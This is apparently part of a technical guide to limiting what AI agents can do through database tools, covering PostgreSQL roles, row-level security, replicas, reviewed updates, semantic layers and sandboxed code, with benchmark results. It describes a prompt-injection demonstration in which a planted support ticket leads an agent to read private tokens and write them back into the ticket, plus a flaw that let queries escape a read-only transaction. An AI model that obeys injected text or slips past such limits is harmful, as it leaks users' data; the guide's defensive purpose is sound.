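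The patterns protect the choice of action better than the action's content. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can change the body of the email. A refund has the same weakness if the model fills in the order number after reading outside text.

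For an agent that answers questions with SQL, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a related design in which generated code processes the query results and the model never reads them. This prevents injected text in the database from influencing the model, but the model also can't notice that a query returned the wrong data and write a better query.

The paper supports the patterns with reasoning and ten case studies, but doesn't measure how many tasks an agent still completes under each pattern. It concludes that developers can secure agents built for one application, but that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models.

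The shop could use an action selector for refunds. The application would give the model the customer's message and only the numbers, dates and prices of her orders. The model would choose the arguments for `issue_refund`, and the application would show the customer the result directly. The model would never read a seller's message or a courier's note, so only the customer could influence the call, and the code would allow refunds only on her own delivered orders. If a refund depended on what the courier wrote, a member of staff would have to read the note.

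## Limiting what a general query tool can reach

A query tool that can read only the logged-in customer's rows might handle many of the requests that the shop's typed tools miss. To build one, the shop can still let `execute_sql(statement)` accept any SQL statement, but reduce the tool's authority by limiting the database account it uses, the server it connects to and the results it returns.

### Why the limits belong in the database

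Database permissions are a more reliable limit than a filter that rejects any query containing a word such as `DELETE`. The filter would block a harmless search for courier notes that contain the word "delete", but allow a `SELECT` that calls a stored function which changes data. A full SQL parser would allow the search, but it couldn't determine what the function does, because the query contains only the function's name. The database checks permissions when it runs a statement, after identifying the tables and columns the statement uses. It also applies the same permissions to statements sent another way, such as by a script the agent wrote.

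An example server for connecting agents to PostgreSQL, which Anthropic published in November 2024, illustrates the difference. Its tool accepted any query. To keep queries read-only, the server's code ran each one inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL rejects writes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw that let a query escape the transaction and change or delete anything the server's database account had permission to change.

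Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the server in May 2025, but the published package kept the flaw and still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August. Datadog Security Labs recommends restricting the database user's privileges in any case, and allowing only `SELECT` would have prevented the deletions. But the server shared its database connections among calls, so an attacker could still change a connection's settings and make other people's queries fail. The repaired code therefore also closes the connection after each call.

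### A role with few permissions

The shop first creates a role that only this tool uses. Tahler recommends a separate role for each set of tools, so that the role's permissions show what the tools can do.

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_reader;
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, product_id, total,
              promised_on, delivered_on)
  ON orders TO support_reader;
```

The role can't read `customers` or `refunds`, because it has no grant on either table, and it can't change any table. It also can't read the delivery addresses in `orders`, because the grant omits that column. A query that begins `SELECT *` fails because the star includes the omitted column, so the tool's description should list the six columns the model can use.

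Stored functions can let a role change tables it can't write to directly. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function, and some functions run with the permissions of the person who created them. If the shop had such a function for issuing refunds, the model could call it from a `SELECT`, even though its role can't write to `refunds`. To prevent this, an administrator has to revoke the permission to call it.

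Google Cloud also recommends a separate identity for agents, but its reason is that administrators can then monitor what the agents do. Its server for Cloud SQL, a database hosting service, runs each statement with the privileges of the database user who is logged in. The server offers both `execute_sql` and `execute_sql_readonly`, but neither tool limits which customers' rows a query can read. The shop's new role doesn't either, so the model could still read the dates and prices of all 400,000 orders.

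### Only the customer's own rows

Row-level security limits which rows a role can see. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, and PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database tests each row against this condition before applying the query's own conditions.

The shop's condition has to identify the customer in a way the model can't alter. Tahler gives an example policy that compares each row's region with a session setting called `app.current_region`. This is safe when a developer has written all the queries. But a session can change such a setting, even from within a `SELECT`, so a model that writes its own SQL could pick a different region. The shop therefore gives each customer a database role, and the tool logs in under that role:

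```sql
CREATE ROLE customer_20617 LOGIN IN ROLE support_reader;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_reader
  USING (customer_id =
         replace(current_user, 'customer_', '')::int);
```

The last two lines take the number from the role's name, so for this role the condition is `customer_id = 20617`. The model no longer has to write the ownership check and can't leave it out. The tool has to log in directly as `customer_20617`, because if it logged in under a more powerful shared role and then switched, the model could write a statement to switch back. A separate program should create the customers' roles, because an account that can create roles has far more authority than the tool needs.

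| Account behind `execute_sql` | Orders one query can read | Orders one query can change |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| `support_reader` without the policy | 400,000, without addresses | 0 |
| A customer's own role, with the policy | 4 on average | 0 |

Once row-level security is on, a role to which no policy applies can't read any rows, so the shop's website and refund tool would lose access to every order unless the shop wrote policies for their roles too. Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass the policies, and a table's owner normally does. A tool that connects with the account that created the tables may therefore bypass every policy on them. Policies also don't cover `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table, so the tool's role must not have permission to run it.

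Mistakes in this layer are common. Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, published in September 2026, reports that the security company UpGuard could read tables in 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in. More than half of the databases contained personal data. Supabase, a hosting service built on PostgreSQL, turns on row-level security for tables that people create in its graphical editor, but not for tables that programs such as coding agents create. Some developers had turned it on but written faulty policies.

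UpGuard examined ordinary web applications, but the same mistakes would expose an agent's database. The shop should log in as two customers and confirm that neither can see the other's orders. It should repeat the test whenever someone adds a table.

### Views that carry the shop's definitions

The role and the policy don't help the model understand the data, so its queries could still miss late orders that haven't arrived. The shop can put a correct definition of "late" into a view:

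```sql
CREATE VIEW my_orders WITH (security_invoker = true) AS
SELECT id, product_id, total, promised_on, delivered_on,
       coalesce(delivered_on, current_date) > promised_on
         AS late
FROM orders;
GRANT SELECT ON my_orders TO support_reader;
```

`coalesce` substitutes today's date when an order has no delivery date. The setting in the first line, available since PostgreSQL 15, makes the view use the permissions of whoever queries it. Without it, the view would use its owner's permissions. If that owner also owned `orders`, each customer could read everybody's orders through the view.

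The default behaviour is useful for staff who analyse the whole business. The shop can define a view of refunds by product and month, which contains no customer IDs, and give the analysts' role permission to read the view but not the tables beneath it. The analysts' agent can then combine and filter the monthly figures freely, but it can't answer questions about the time of day of refunds unless somebody adds that data to the view.

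### A read-only replica

Managers' questions often involve many more rows than customers' questions, and a slow query can delay the shop's website. The agent can instead query a replica, a second server that continuously copies changes from the main one, so the main server doesn't have to do that work.

A replica also enforces read-only access more strictly than a read-only transaction does. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* explains that a session on a replica can't turn off the read-only setting or write even to a temporary table. An administrator can't grant permissions on the replica, so the shop creates its roles and policies on the main server, and the replica copies them.

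The strict setting protects only the replica's data. A query can still call a function that acts outside the database, or write to another database through a link. The setting also ends if the main server fails and the replica takes over. Sessions stay connected during the switch and can then start transactions that write, so the agent's role should lack write permission on the replica as well.

Changes reach the replica after a delay, so the agent might tell a customer that the shop hasn't recorded her refund when it was recorded a moment ago. Long queries can lengthen the delay, because if a change from the main server conflicts with a running query, the replica has to postpone the change or cancel the query. Administrators set how long the replica can postpone a change. A high limit suits a manager's long calculations but can leave everyone else who uses the replica with older data.

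### Limits on time and size

PostgreSQL can cancel a statement that runs too long, but a session can change its own time limit, so the tool's code should time each query and cancel slow ones from a second connection. Google Cloud warns that statements sent to its `execute_sql` tool can time out after 30 seconds and the server truncates responses above 10 MB.

A cap of that size does little to protect private data. At 25 characters each, the email addresses of all 100,000 customers take up 2.5 MB and would fit in a single response. A cap on rows is even weaker, because a query can put every address in one row. Even if the shop's tool returned at most 10 kB per call and allowed 20 calls per session, an agent whose role could read the addresses could collect 8,000 of them in that session. A column grant that omits the addresses prevents this leak, which a size cap only slows.

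### Copies and branches

Some work needs unrestricted SQL. An agent testing a new layout for the `orders` table, for example, would have to create, change and drop tables. It can do this safely on a disposable copy of the database, provided the shop removes customers' personal data first.

Several hosting companies make such copies on request. Tiger Data's *Best practices for AI agents* recommends giving an agent a fork, an isolated copy that it can change and then discard. A separate read-only mode can protect every database service tagged as production while the agent works on the others. Supabase's `create_branch` tool sets up a development database, called a branch, with the same structural changes already applied to production. Its `merge_branch` tool later applies the branch's own structural changes to production.

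Permission to copy a database can be more dangerous than the work an agent does on the copy. In Google Cloud's list of predefined roles for its server, cloning a database requires Cloud SQL Admin, which also allows its holder to restore backups and change the live database's settings. An administrator can define a narrower role, or a person can make the clone and give the agent a credential that works only there. An agent that holds both `create_branch` and `merge_branch` can move its own changes into production, so a developer who has read the changes should do the merge instead.

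A copy can also contain less than the original. The DuckDB MCP extension's *Security Guide* suggests exporting the data that agents may see to a separate file. DuckDB, the small database program that Block uses for calendars, can open a database read-only, so no statement can change it. The extension's tool for changing data is off by default. Even after a developer turns it on, it rejects statements that load program libraries, attach other databases or change settings, unless the developer allows those separately. Such statements could let an agent get around the other limits.

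### Changes that someone reviews

Staff occasionally need a change to live data that no typed tool can make. Suppose a courier goes on strike and a manager wants to move the promised date of every undelivered order due that week. The model can write the `UPDATE`, and the tool's code can rehearse it before anything becomes permanent:

1. The code opens a transaction and runs the model's statement.
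2. The database reports that the statement changed 312 rows, and the code saves a sample of them.
3. The code rolls the transaction back, so that other programs can use those rows again.
4. The manager sees the statement, the count and the sample, and approves or rejects the change.
5. If she approves, the code runs the statement again and commits it only if the count is still 312.

An `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause would report 400,000 rows, and the manager would probably notice. The code has to accept only one statement at a time and keep control of the transaction. Otherwise the model could commit an unreviewed change, much as queries could escape the transaction in Anthropic's example server.

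The role still needs limits, because reviewers make mistakes. If the shop lets the role change only the column `promised_on`, a careless approval can't alter prices or delete orders. Reviewers are more likely to miss a wrong change that looks plausible, such as an update to 312 orders from the wrong week. A rollback also doesn't reverse effects outside the database. If a stored function emails customers about new dates, the emails go out during the rehearsal.

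For mistakes that pass the review, the shop needs a backup that the agent's credential can't delete, which PocketOS lacked. The role that makes the backup must be able to see every row. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that row-level security could silently omit rows from a backup, and describes a setting that makes the database report an error instead. Staff should also occasionally restore a backup to a spare server to confirm that it works and learn how long restoring takes. Even then, a shop that backs up nightly can lose up to a day's orders.

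### The Supabase demonstration

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarises an attack on a setup with few of these limits. A team at General Analysis imagined a developer asking Cursor, a programming tool, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reads them through Supabase's MCP server, under a privileged role that bypasses row-level security. An attacker has submitted a ticket containing instructions for the agent. The agent may follow them, read a table of private access tokens and write the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

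Each of these steps was ordinary SQL that the role permitted. The attack worked because one server gave the agent access to private data, text written by a stranger and a place to send the results. Willison points out that read-only mode would have blocked that last step, since the agent couldn't have written to the ticket. He still considers read-only access to such a database an enormous risk.

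A limited role would have reduced the damage differently. If the shop's agent reads a malicious delivery note during a customer's chat, its role can query only that customer's orders, whatever instructions the note contains. An agent that helps staff with everyone's tickets needs a broader role, so a stranger's text could do more harm. The shop could at least deny that role access to tables of passwords and tokens, which nobody needs to answer a ticket.

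In its September 2025 reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, Supabase stressed that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also objected that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security. That objection is consistent with the demonstration, since the database correctly applied its rules to a role they exempt.

Supabase had already added warnings to query results, telling the model not to follow commands it found in them. It had tested these warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase concedes that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data. That advice suits developers who are building an application, which is what Supabase designed its server for. The shop's support agent can't follow it, because customers ask about their real orders.

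Supabase recommends restricting its current server to one project and to read-only access. According to its documentation, neither restriction applies if a developer enters the server's address without parameters. The agent can then read and write to every project in the organisation, and every group of tools is on except the one for file storage. The addresses that Supabase's dashboard generates include parameters that can set both restrictions. In read-only mode, the server runs SQL as a read-only PostgreSQL user, so the database itself blocks writes, and the server turns off the other tools that make changes.

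The server described in ClickHouse's *Remote MCP in Cloud* is safer because all its tools are read-only, and administrators have to enable it for each database service before an agent can connect. A developer who forgets a parameter there can still expose data, but the agent can't delete it.

### One tool per SQL verb

The model isn't told about the restrictions these layers impose, so an agent may plan a long task and discover only at the end that its role can't write to the database. In *BridgeScope* (2026), Weng, Liu and colleagues tested a way to avoid this wasted work. BridgeScope is a set of database tools from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the researchers published a version for PostgreSQL.

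BridgeScope replaces `execute_sql` with one tool for each SQL verb, such as `select`, `insert`, `update` and `delete`. A user's agent gets the `update` tool only if the user may update at least one table. An agent working for a sales assistant with read-only access therefore gets only `select`, while one working for a manager with full access gets every tool. Users can also block their agent from particular tools or tables that they themselves have permission to use.

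When the agent asks for the database's structure, BridgeScope marks which tables the user may access. It then checks the tables in each statement before passing the statement to the database, in case the model ignores the marks or an attacker manipulates the model. Three further tools, `begin`, `commit` and `rollback`, let the agent control transactions explicitly.

Weng and colleagues compared this design with a server that offered a tool for reading the database structure and an `execute_sql` tool. They took 150 reading tasks from BIRD, a standard test of how well models write SQL, and adapted others into 150 tasks that insert, update or delete rows. They ran agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 4.

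The agents completed the tasks with comparable accuracy under both designs, and used similar numbers of tokens when the user had all the necessary permissions. Splitting `execute_sql` by verb thus cost almost nothing. The designs differed on tasks that the user had no permission to perform:

| Task | Model | Tokens with BridgeScope | Tokens with `execute_sql` | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change data, for a user who can only read | GPT-4o | 3,072 | 6,391 | 52% |
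| | Claude 4 | 2,194 | 12,109 | 82% |
| Read tables closed to the user | GPT-4o | 3,585 | 5,124 | 30% |
| | Claude 4 | 4,515 | 6,496 | 30% |
| Change tables closed to the user | GPT-4o | 3,292 | 5,091 | 35% |
| | Claude 4 | 4,632 | 7,093 | 35% |

The saving was largest when a read-only user asked for a change, because the agent could see from its list of tools that it couldn't make one. With `execute_sql`, it typically had to write a statement and wait for the database to reject it. The shop could get some of this benefit by listing the role's permissions in the tool's description.

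With BridgeScope, the agents also opened a transaction almost every time they needed one, but they rarely did with `execute_sql`. Transactions matter for tasks with several changes, such as recording a day's sales and refunds together. The separate tools may not be the only reason for the difference, because BridgeScope also comes with a prompt that Weng and colleagues wrote partly to encourage correct use of transactions. They attribute BridgeScope's performance to both.

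BridgeScope also includes a `proxy` tool, which sends the result of one tool directly to another. In 30 tasks, agents had to train machine learning models on a table of 20,000 house records, which meant moving the whole table from the database to the training tool. They completed every task with `proxy`, using about 13,000 to 16,000 tokens on average, and none without it, because the table didn't fit in the model's input. Keeping the rows out of the model's input also prevents any injected text in them from influencing the model. But `proxy` lets the model supply a small function that converts the data between formats, so a developer would need to run that function in an isolated environment.

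Splitting the tools by SQL verb limits which operations a call can perform, but each tool still accepts SQL text. An agent with the `update` tool can leave out the `WHERE` clause and change every row in a table, just as it could with `execute_sql`. Weng and colleagues report that BridgeScope blocked all the violations they tried, so they omit further security evaluation. They don't say how many attempts they made or how hard they tried to get past the checks.

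If BridgeScope's check fails, the database still enforces the user's own permissions. It doesn't enforce the additional blocks a user chooses unless someone also builds them into a role. A manager who wants to keep an agent away from the salary table should therefore give it a role without access to that table, and use BridgeScope to tell the model about the limit.

### What read-only access still allows

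Suppose the shop gives its managers' agent a role that can read `orders` and `customers` but can't write to the database. The agent can still disclose anything the role can read. Supabase calls prompt injection its main concern even in read-only mode, because text in the database may cause a model to reveal other data. If the agent can also send email or display images from the web, the data can leave the company without any change to the database.

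Queries also use computing time. If the model compares orders with each other but omits the condition for matching them, the database has to combine every order with every other, which makes 400,000 × 400,000, or 160 billion, pairs. At ten million pairs per second, the query would run for almost four and a half hours. A 30-second limit would stop it, but an agent that ran it 20 times would still occupy the database for ten minutes. If the hosting company charges for computing time, the failed attempts also cost money.

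Wrong answers that look right are the hardest failures to notice. Models sometimes write a valid query that calculates the wrong thing, and limits on the tool can add errors. Under Tahler's regional policy, a manager who asks for the company's total sales gets the total for one region. PostgreSQL leaves out the other regions' rows without an error, so the model gets no sign that the figure is incomplete. A truncated result or an out-of-date replica can cause the same problem.

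The shop's code can give the model some of the missing information by adding a line to each result, such as "Northern region only, data as of 14:02, complete result". The model can then include this in its answer to the manager, who can ask for access to the other regions if she needs the company's total.

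## Designs between free SQL and single-purpose tools

A note that says "complete result" doesn't help the manager if the query counted the wrong thing. The shop can prevent many such mistakes by letting the model choose what to ask for while developers fix more of how the software answers. Three designs do this in different ways:

| Design | What the model writes | What developers fix |
|---|---|---|
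| Semantic layer | A metric, dimensions and filters | The meaning of each metric and the joins between tables |
| Stored query with filters | Values for optional filters | The rest of the query |
| Code over typed tools | A program | The functions that the program can call |

### Semantic layers

The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a semantic layer as a formal mapping between business concepts and database tables. The model expresses a question in business terms, and software turns it into SQL.

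Suppose a manager asks in October 2026 for late orders by product last month. Some of the shop's orders go out in two parcels, and a table called `parcels` records when each parcel arrived. With `execute_sql`, the model might write:

```sql
SELECT o.product_id, count(*) AS late_orders
FROM orders o
JOIN parcels p ON p.order_id = o.id
WHERE p.delivered_on > o.promised_on
  AND o.promised_on >= '2026-09-01'
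  AND o.promised_on < '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY o.product_id;
```

The join produces one row per parcel, so the query counts an order twice if both of its parcels came late. Say the shop had 60 late orders for lamps, each in one parcel, and 40 late orders for desks, each in two late parcels. The SQL is valid, so the database returns 60 lamps and 80 desks without an error, and the manager investigates the wrong product first.

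In a semantic layer, a developer writes the definitions once. The format below is simplified:

```yaml
metrics:
  late_orders:
    count_distinct: orders.id
    where: coalesce(parcels.delivered_on, current_date)
           > orders.promised_on
    date: orders.promised_on
dimensions:
  product: orders.product_id
joins:
  parcels: parcels.order_id = orders.id
```

The model then makes this call to `query_metric`:

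```json
{
  "metric": "late_orders",
  "group_by": ["product"],
  "period": "2026-09"
}
```

The software generates a similar join but counts each order number once, so it reports 60 lamps and 40 desks. It also includes overdue parcels that haven't arrived, which the model's query missed. The definition also specifies which date "last month" refers to, since a manager could mean the order date, the promised date or the delivery date.

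A few definitions cover many questions. With 20 metrics, 56 ways to choose up to two of ten dimensions, and 24 months of data, the model can make 20 × 56 × 24 = 26,880 different requests, before any filters. But none of them can show which customers stopped ordering after a late delivery unless someone defines a metric for that. The model can also choose the wrong metric, such as `late_parcels` when the manager meant orders. If a definition is wrong, everyone gets the same wrong figure, although a developer can correct the definition in one place.

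The tool only reads data, but narrow filters can still reveal private details. If only one customer bought a desk on 3 September, the refund total for desks on that day is her refund. The shop can leave customers out of the dimensions and have the software withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, five orders.

The main drawback is upkeep. When the shop began splitting orders into parcels, somebody had to change the definition of `late_orders`. *CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues), which describes a data analysis system at the Chinese company Baidu, notes that commercial products mostly rely on people to define metrics and dimensions by hand. In Baidu's system, an agent prepares views that replace complicated joins. This saves labour, but it can't settle questions of policy, such as whether an order with one late parcel counts as late.

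### What the comparisons measured

dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, compared it with SQL written by models. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, used 11 questions about an invented insurance company and ran each one 20 times. The layer couldn't express three of the questions at first, because they required joins across too many tables. An AI model then wrote three additional prepared tables, which brought all 11 questions within the layer's reach.

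| Questions | SQL by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SQL by GPT-5.3 Codex | Layer with Sonnet | Layer with Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that the layer could express | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Three that it couldn't | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| All 11, with the prepared tables | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

The prepared tables raised the accuracy of model-written SQL by 25.5 points for Sonnet and 19.6 for Codex. The semantic layer was still more accurate, by 8.2 and 15.9 points respectively. A team that can't build a semantic layer may therefore get much of the benefit from clear tables or views.

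The test favours the layer in one important respect, because its tables were prepared to answer these 11 questions, while a real layer would have to handle questions its developers hadn't seen. The test also helps the models that wrote SQL, because they received the description of the entire database, which Ganz and Perigaud concede isn't practical for larger databases.

Ganz and Perigaud put more weight on how the two methods fail. A question outside the layer produces an error message, while model-written SQL can produce a plausible wrong number. The layer can still silently return wrong data if the model picks the wrong metric or dimensions, although Ganz and Perigaud claim it never does. In a preliminary run, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 87.5% on the questions the layer could express, which is the score for missing one of the eight questions every time.

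A layer can let the model write its own queries instead of choosing from a list of metrics. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports a test in which the model wrote queries in PyDough, a small language from the data company Bodo. The model can filter, group and combine data freely, but it follows relationships declared in advance and never writes a join. A compiler turns each query into SQL. If the model refers to a relationship that doesn't exist, the compiler reports an error before anything reaches the database.

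This system answered all 220 runs of dbt's questions correctly without the prepared tables. It had inferred the relationships by profiling the data beforehand, so nobody modelled them by hand. But it also generated three candidate queries for each question, compared their results and called the model again when the results differed. Some of the improvement probably came from those extra attempts. Bodo also has the same kind of commercial interest as dbt Labs.

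Some semantic layers are only documents that the model reads before writing its own SQL. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested a 4 kB document that defined terms such as sales and region, using 100 questions about a retail database. Their company, Cube, sells a semantic layer. Three models answered about 68% of the questions correctly with the document, compared with 46% to 51% without it. Each model had one attempt per question and no chance to correct its query. The short document improved accuracy, but it didn't restrict what the models could query, so it can't replace a limit on their authority.

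AtScale, another vendor, announced the newest comparison in October 2026. It used BIRD-Interact, a difficult test with ambiguous questions, messy data and a simulated user who can clarify what they want. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026) reports that GPT-5 completed only 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17% in another. AtScale selected 410 business questions and reports that its layer made seven models 1.7 to 2.4 times as accurate. On 317 questions with a verifiable answer, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 46% to 93%.

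For the 410 questions, AtScale compared each model's best overall score from three runs with the layer against its score from a single run without it. Picking the best of three would usually add only a couple of points on a test this size, so it doesn't explain the doubling. It matters more whether AtScale wrote its definitions knowing the test questions, as happened with dbt's prepared tables. All four comparisons come from companies that sell such software. Agreed definitions helped in each one, but the size of the gain on unforeseen questions is uncertain.

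### How well models write SQL in late 2026

The case for a semantic layer weakens as models get better at writing SQL. Researchers mostly track that improvement with BIRD and Spider 2.0, two collections of questions with reference answers.

People score 92.96% on BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the BIRD leaderboard rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026, and puts GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s. General models had scored lower not long before. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gives about 73% for GPT-5.5 and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 80% for Google's specialised system.

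Zhu and colleagues also trained their own model, which passed the human score on a corrected set of BIRD questions. It wrote 16 queries for each question and took an answer from the largest group whose results agreed, at a cost of 56 cents per question. The accompanying technical report, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), claims only parity with humans because the human score lies within the model's margin of error.

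The Spider 2.0 test uses larger databases, often with more than 1,000 columns, and its answers can run to over 100 lines of SQL. The top score on the main leaderboard of XLANG Lab's official page, *Spider 2.0*, is 90.31%. An agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 23.58%.

But many of the reference answers are wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of 498 BIRD examples checked by SQL experts. One question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference answer also counted kindergarten. The paper also reports errors in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0 examples with public answers, though the benchmark's maintainers updated the answers after they were copied for the audit. Correcting 100 BIRD questions raised one agent's score from 62% to 81% and moved it from seventh place to first among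 16.

In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) at Google reached a similar conclusion. Flawed reference answers caused more than two thirds of the apparent failures they examined on BIRD and two older tests. Leaderboard scores can therefore understate what models can do, and small differences between scores mean little.

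The size of the database matters as well. *Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?*, from the database company MotherDuck, reports 95% accuracy on a BIRD subset for three models that saw only the table definitions. The company cautions that these databases average seven tables, with simple joins.

The shop's database is about that small, so a current model would probably get most of its joins right. The harder problem is words such as "late", which the tables don't define. Better models have made some other errors rare. When Elastic switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, syntax errors in queries for its own database language fell from about 28% to 4%, although a query with correct syntax can still count desks twice.

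### Stored queries with flexible filters

Customers' requests rarely need metrics. They mostly want to find some of their own orders, by date, product or status. The shop could write a separate template for each combination, but one stored query with optional filters can cover them all:

```sql
SELECT id, product_id, total, promised_on, delivered_on
FROM my_orders
WHERE ($1::boolean IS NULL OR late = $1)
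  AND ($2::int IS NULL OR product_id = $2)
  AND ($3::date IS NULL OR promised_on >= $3)
ORDER BY promised_on DESC LIMIT 20;
```

The tool's signature is `find_my_orders(late, product_id, since)`. If the model leaves out a filter, the application passes an empty value and the database ignores that condition. Three optional filters can be combined in eight ways, and six in 64, so this one tool replaces many templates. The query runs under the customer's own database role and reads the view from the previous section, so no combination of filters returns another customer's order.

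The model can't search for orders that were either late or over $100, because the query requires every filter to match. It also can't group orders or compare them with each other. A developer can add a filter by writing one more condition in the query and one more parameter in the schema, but long parameter lists confuse models. Elastic tries to keep each tool below ten parameters, with fewer than five of them mandatory.

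Optional filters are dangerous in a tool that changes data. If both filters in `cancel_orders(product_id, before)` were optional, a call with neither would cancel every order the tool can reach, like an `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause. A tool that changes an order should require that order's number.

The official server of Linear, the work-tracking program, uses this approach for its reading tools. Linear's API accepts GraphQL queries, and requesting one person's issues takes a filter nested three levels deep. In *The Linear Team Made a Good MCP*, a review for the software company Fiberplane, Lea found that the server replaces this filter with a single parameter, `assigneeId`. Other parameters select the team and the status. The descriptions also explain coded values, such as 1 for an urgent issue.

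At the time of that review, the server had 23 tools, and their definitions took 17,300 tokens, or about 750 each. An agent needed four calls to create an issue for a colleague called Sarah: three to find her ID, the team's ID and the label's ID, and one to create the issue. Block's own server for Linear, which lets the model write GraphQL, needs fewer tools but gives the model much more freedom in what it requests.

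GitLab stores whole GraphQL operations and lets the model supply only the values. Its developer guide, *MCP GraphQL Integration*, tells programmers to keep each operation in its own file. Whenever GitLab builds its software, an automated test compares these files with the current GraphQL schema. If a programmer renames a field that a tool uses, the build fails, so the mistake doesn't reach a customer's agent. The test checks only whether an operation fits the schema, not whether it answers the right question.

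When an agent calls a tool, GitLab checks the arguments against declared types and rejects any argument it doesn't recognise. It then runs the operation with the permissions of the user and the access token. GitLab's guide says a new tool should take under 50 lines of code and rules out a proxy that would accept any query.

A tool limited to one operation can still do other things if its input can contain commands. GitLab comments, for example, can include quick actions, which are lines such as `/close` that change an issue when someone posts them. A manipulated agent could therefore close an issue with a tool that is only supposed to add text. To prevent this, the code of GitLab's tool for adding comments rejects any that contain quick actions.

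### Code that calls typed tools

Stored queries and semantic layers help an agent read data, but they don't let it act on what it finds. Suppose a customer writes, "Refund $5 on each of my orders that came late." The agent could call `my_late_orders` once and `issue_refund` for each result, with the model reading the conversation again every time. Alternatively, the model can write one program that makes all the calls:

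```python
results = []
for order in my_late_orders(days=90):
    results.append(issue_refund(
        order_id=order["id"], amount_cents=500, reason="late"))
print(results)
```

The program runs in a sandbox with no network connection, no database password and no access to the shop's files. Its only way out is through the two functions:

1. The program calls `my_late_orders`. The sandbox passes the request to the shop's application, which fills in the customer's ID from the login and returns three orders.
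2. The program calls `issue_refund` for the first order. The application checks the arguments, and the tool's code checks the owner, the dates and the amount, exactly as it would for a call from the model.
3. The program repeats this for the other two orders.
4. The sandbox sends the printed text to the model, which writes the reply to the customer.

| Order | Price | What `issue_refund` returns |
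|---|---|---|
| 81442 | $50 | The refund on this order is 500 cents. |
| 81517 | $40 | The refund on this order is 4000 cents. |
| 81630 | $3 | The amount must be from 1 to 300 cents. |

The shop had already refunded order 81517 in full, so the tool paid nothing more and reported the earlier refund. The third order cost less than $5, so the tool refused. A model can understand the tool's written replies, but a program that counted every reply containing "refund" as a success would get the total wrong. Functions that programs call should return separate fields, such as a status and an amount.

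The program can combine operations with much of the freedom that free SQL offers. It can loop, add up prices, or refund only the most expensive late order. It can't read another customer's order or change a delivery date, because neither function allows that. As with BridgeScope's `proxy` tool, the rows stay out of the model's input unless the program prints them. The shop has to maintain the sandbox as well as the functions, and a flaw in the sandbox could expose anything else on that machine.

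#### Why loops need caps

A cap on the number of calls matters much more when a program makes them. Suppose an agent has a tool that can refund any order in full, with no cap per session, and the average refund is $50. If the model makes each call itself, one every five seconds, a runaway agent issues 720 refunds in an hour, worth $36,000. If a program calls the tool in a loop 100 times per second, it issues 360,000 refunds in an hour, worth $18 million. An hourly check by staff would limit the loss in the first case but be nearly useless in the second.

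The application has to enforce the cap, because the model writes the program and could leave the cap out. The application should also count calls across the whole session, since an agent that reaches the limit in one program can start another. The 20-call cap in `issue_refund` meets both conditions.

Some legitimate jobs exceed any sensible cap, such as correcting the status of 312 orders after a courier strike. For these jobs, the application could record the changes the program requests without carrying them out. A manager could then approve the complete list, which is easier to review than 312 separate requests.

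A program can also stop halfway, for instance if the sandbox times out after seven of ten refunds. The model will probably run it again. The database allows only one refund per order, so the second run issues only the remaining three. With a tool such as `send_email`, a second run would resend the first seven emails unless the application recognised them as duplicates.

#### Token savings and task success

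*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests CodeAct, a method in which the model writes Python instead of making separate tool calls. Across 17 models, CodeAct raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points on tasks that required several tools. Those models were much weaker than current ones at planning long chains of calls, so the gain may be smaller today.

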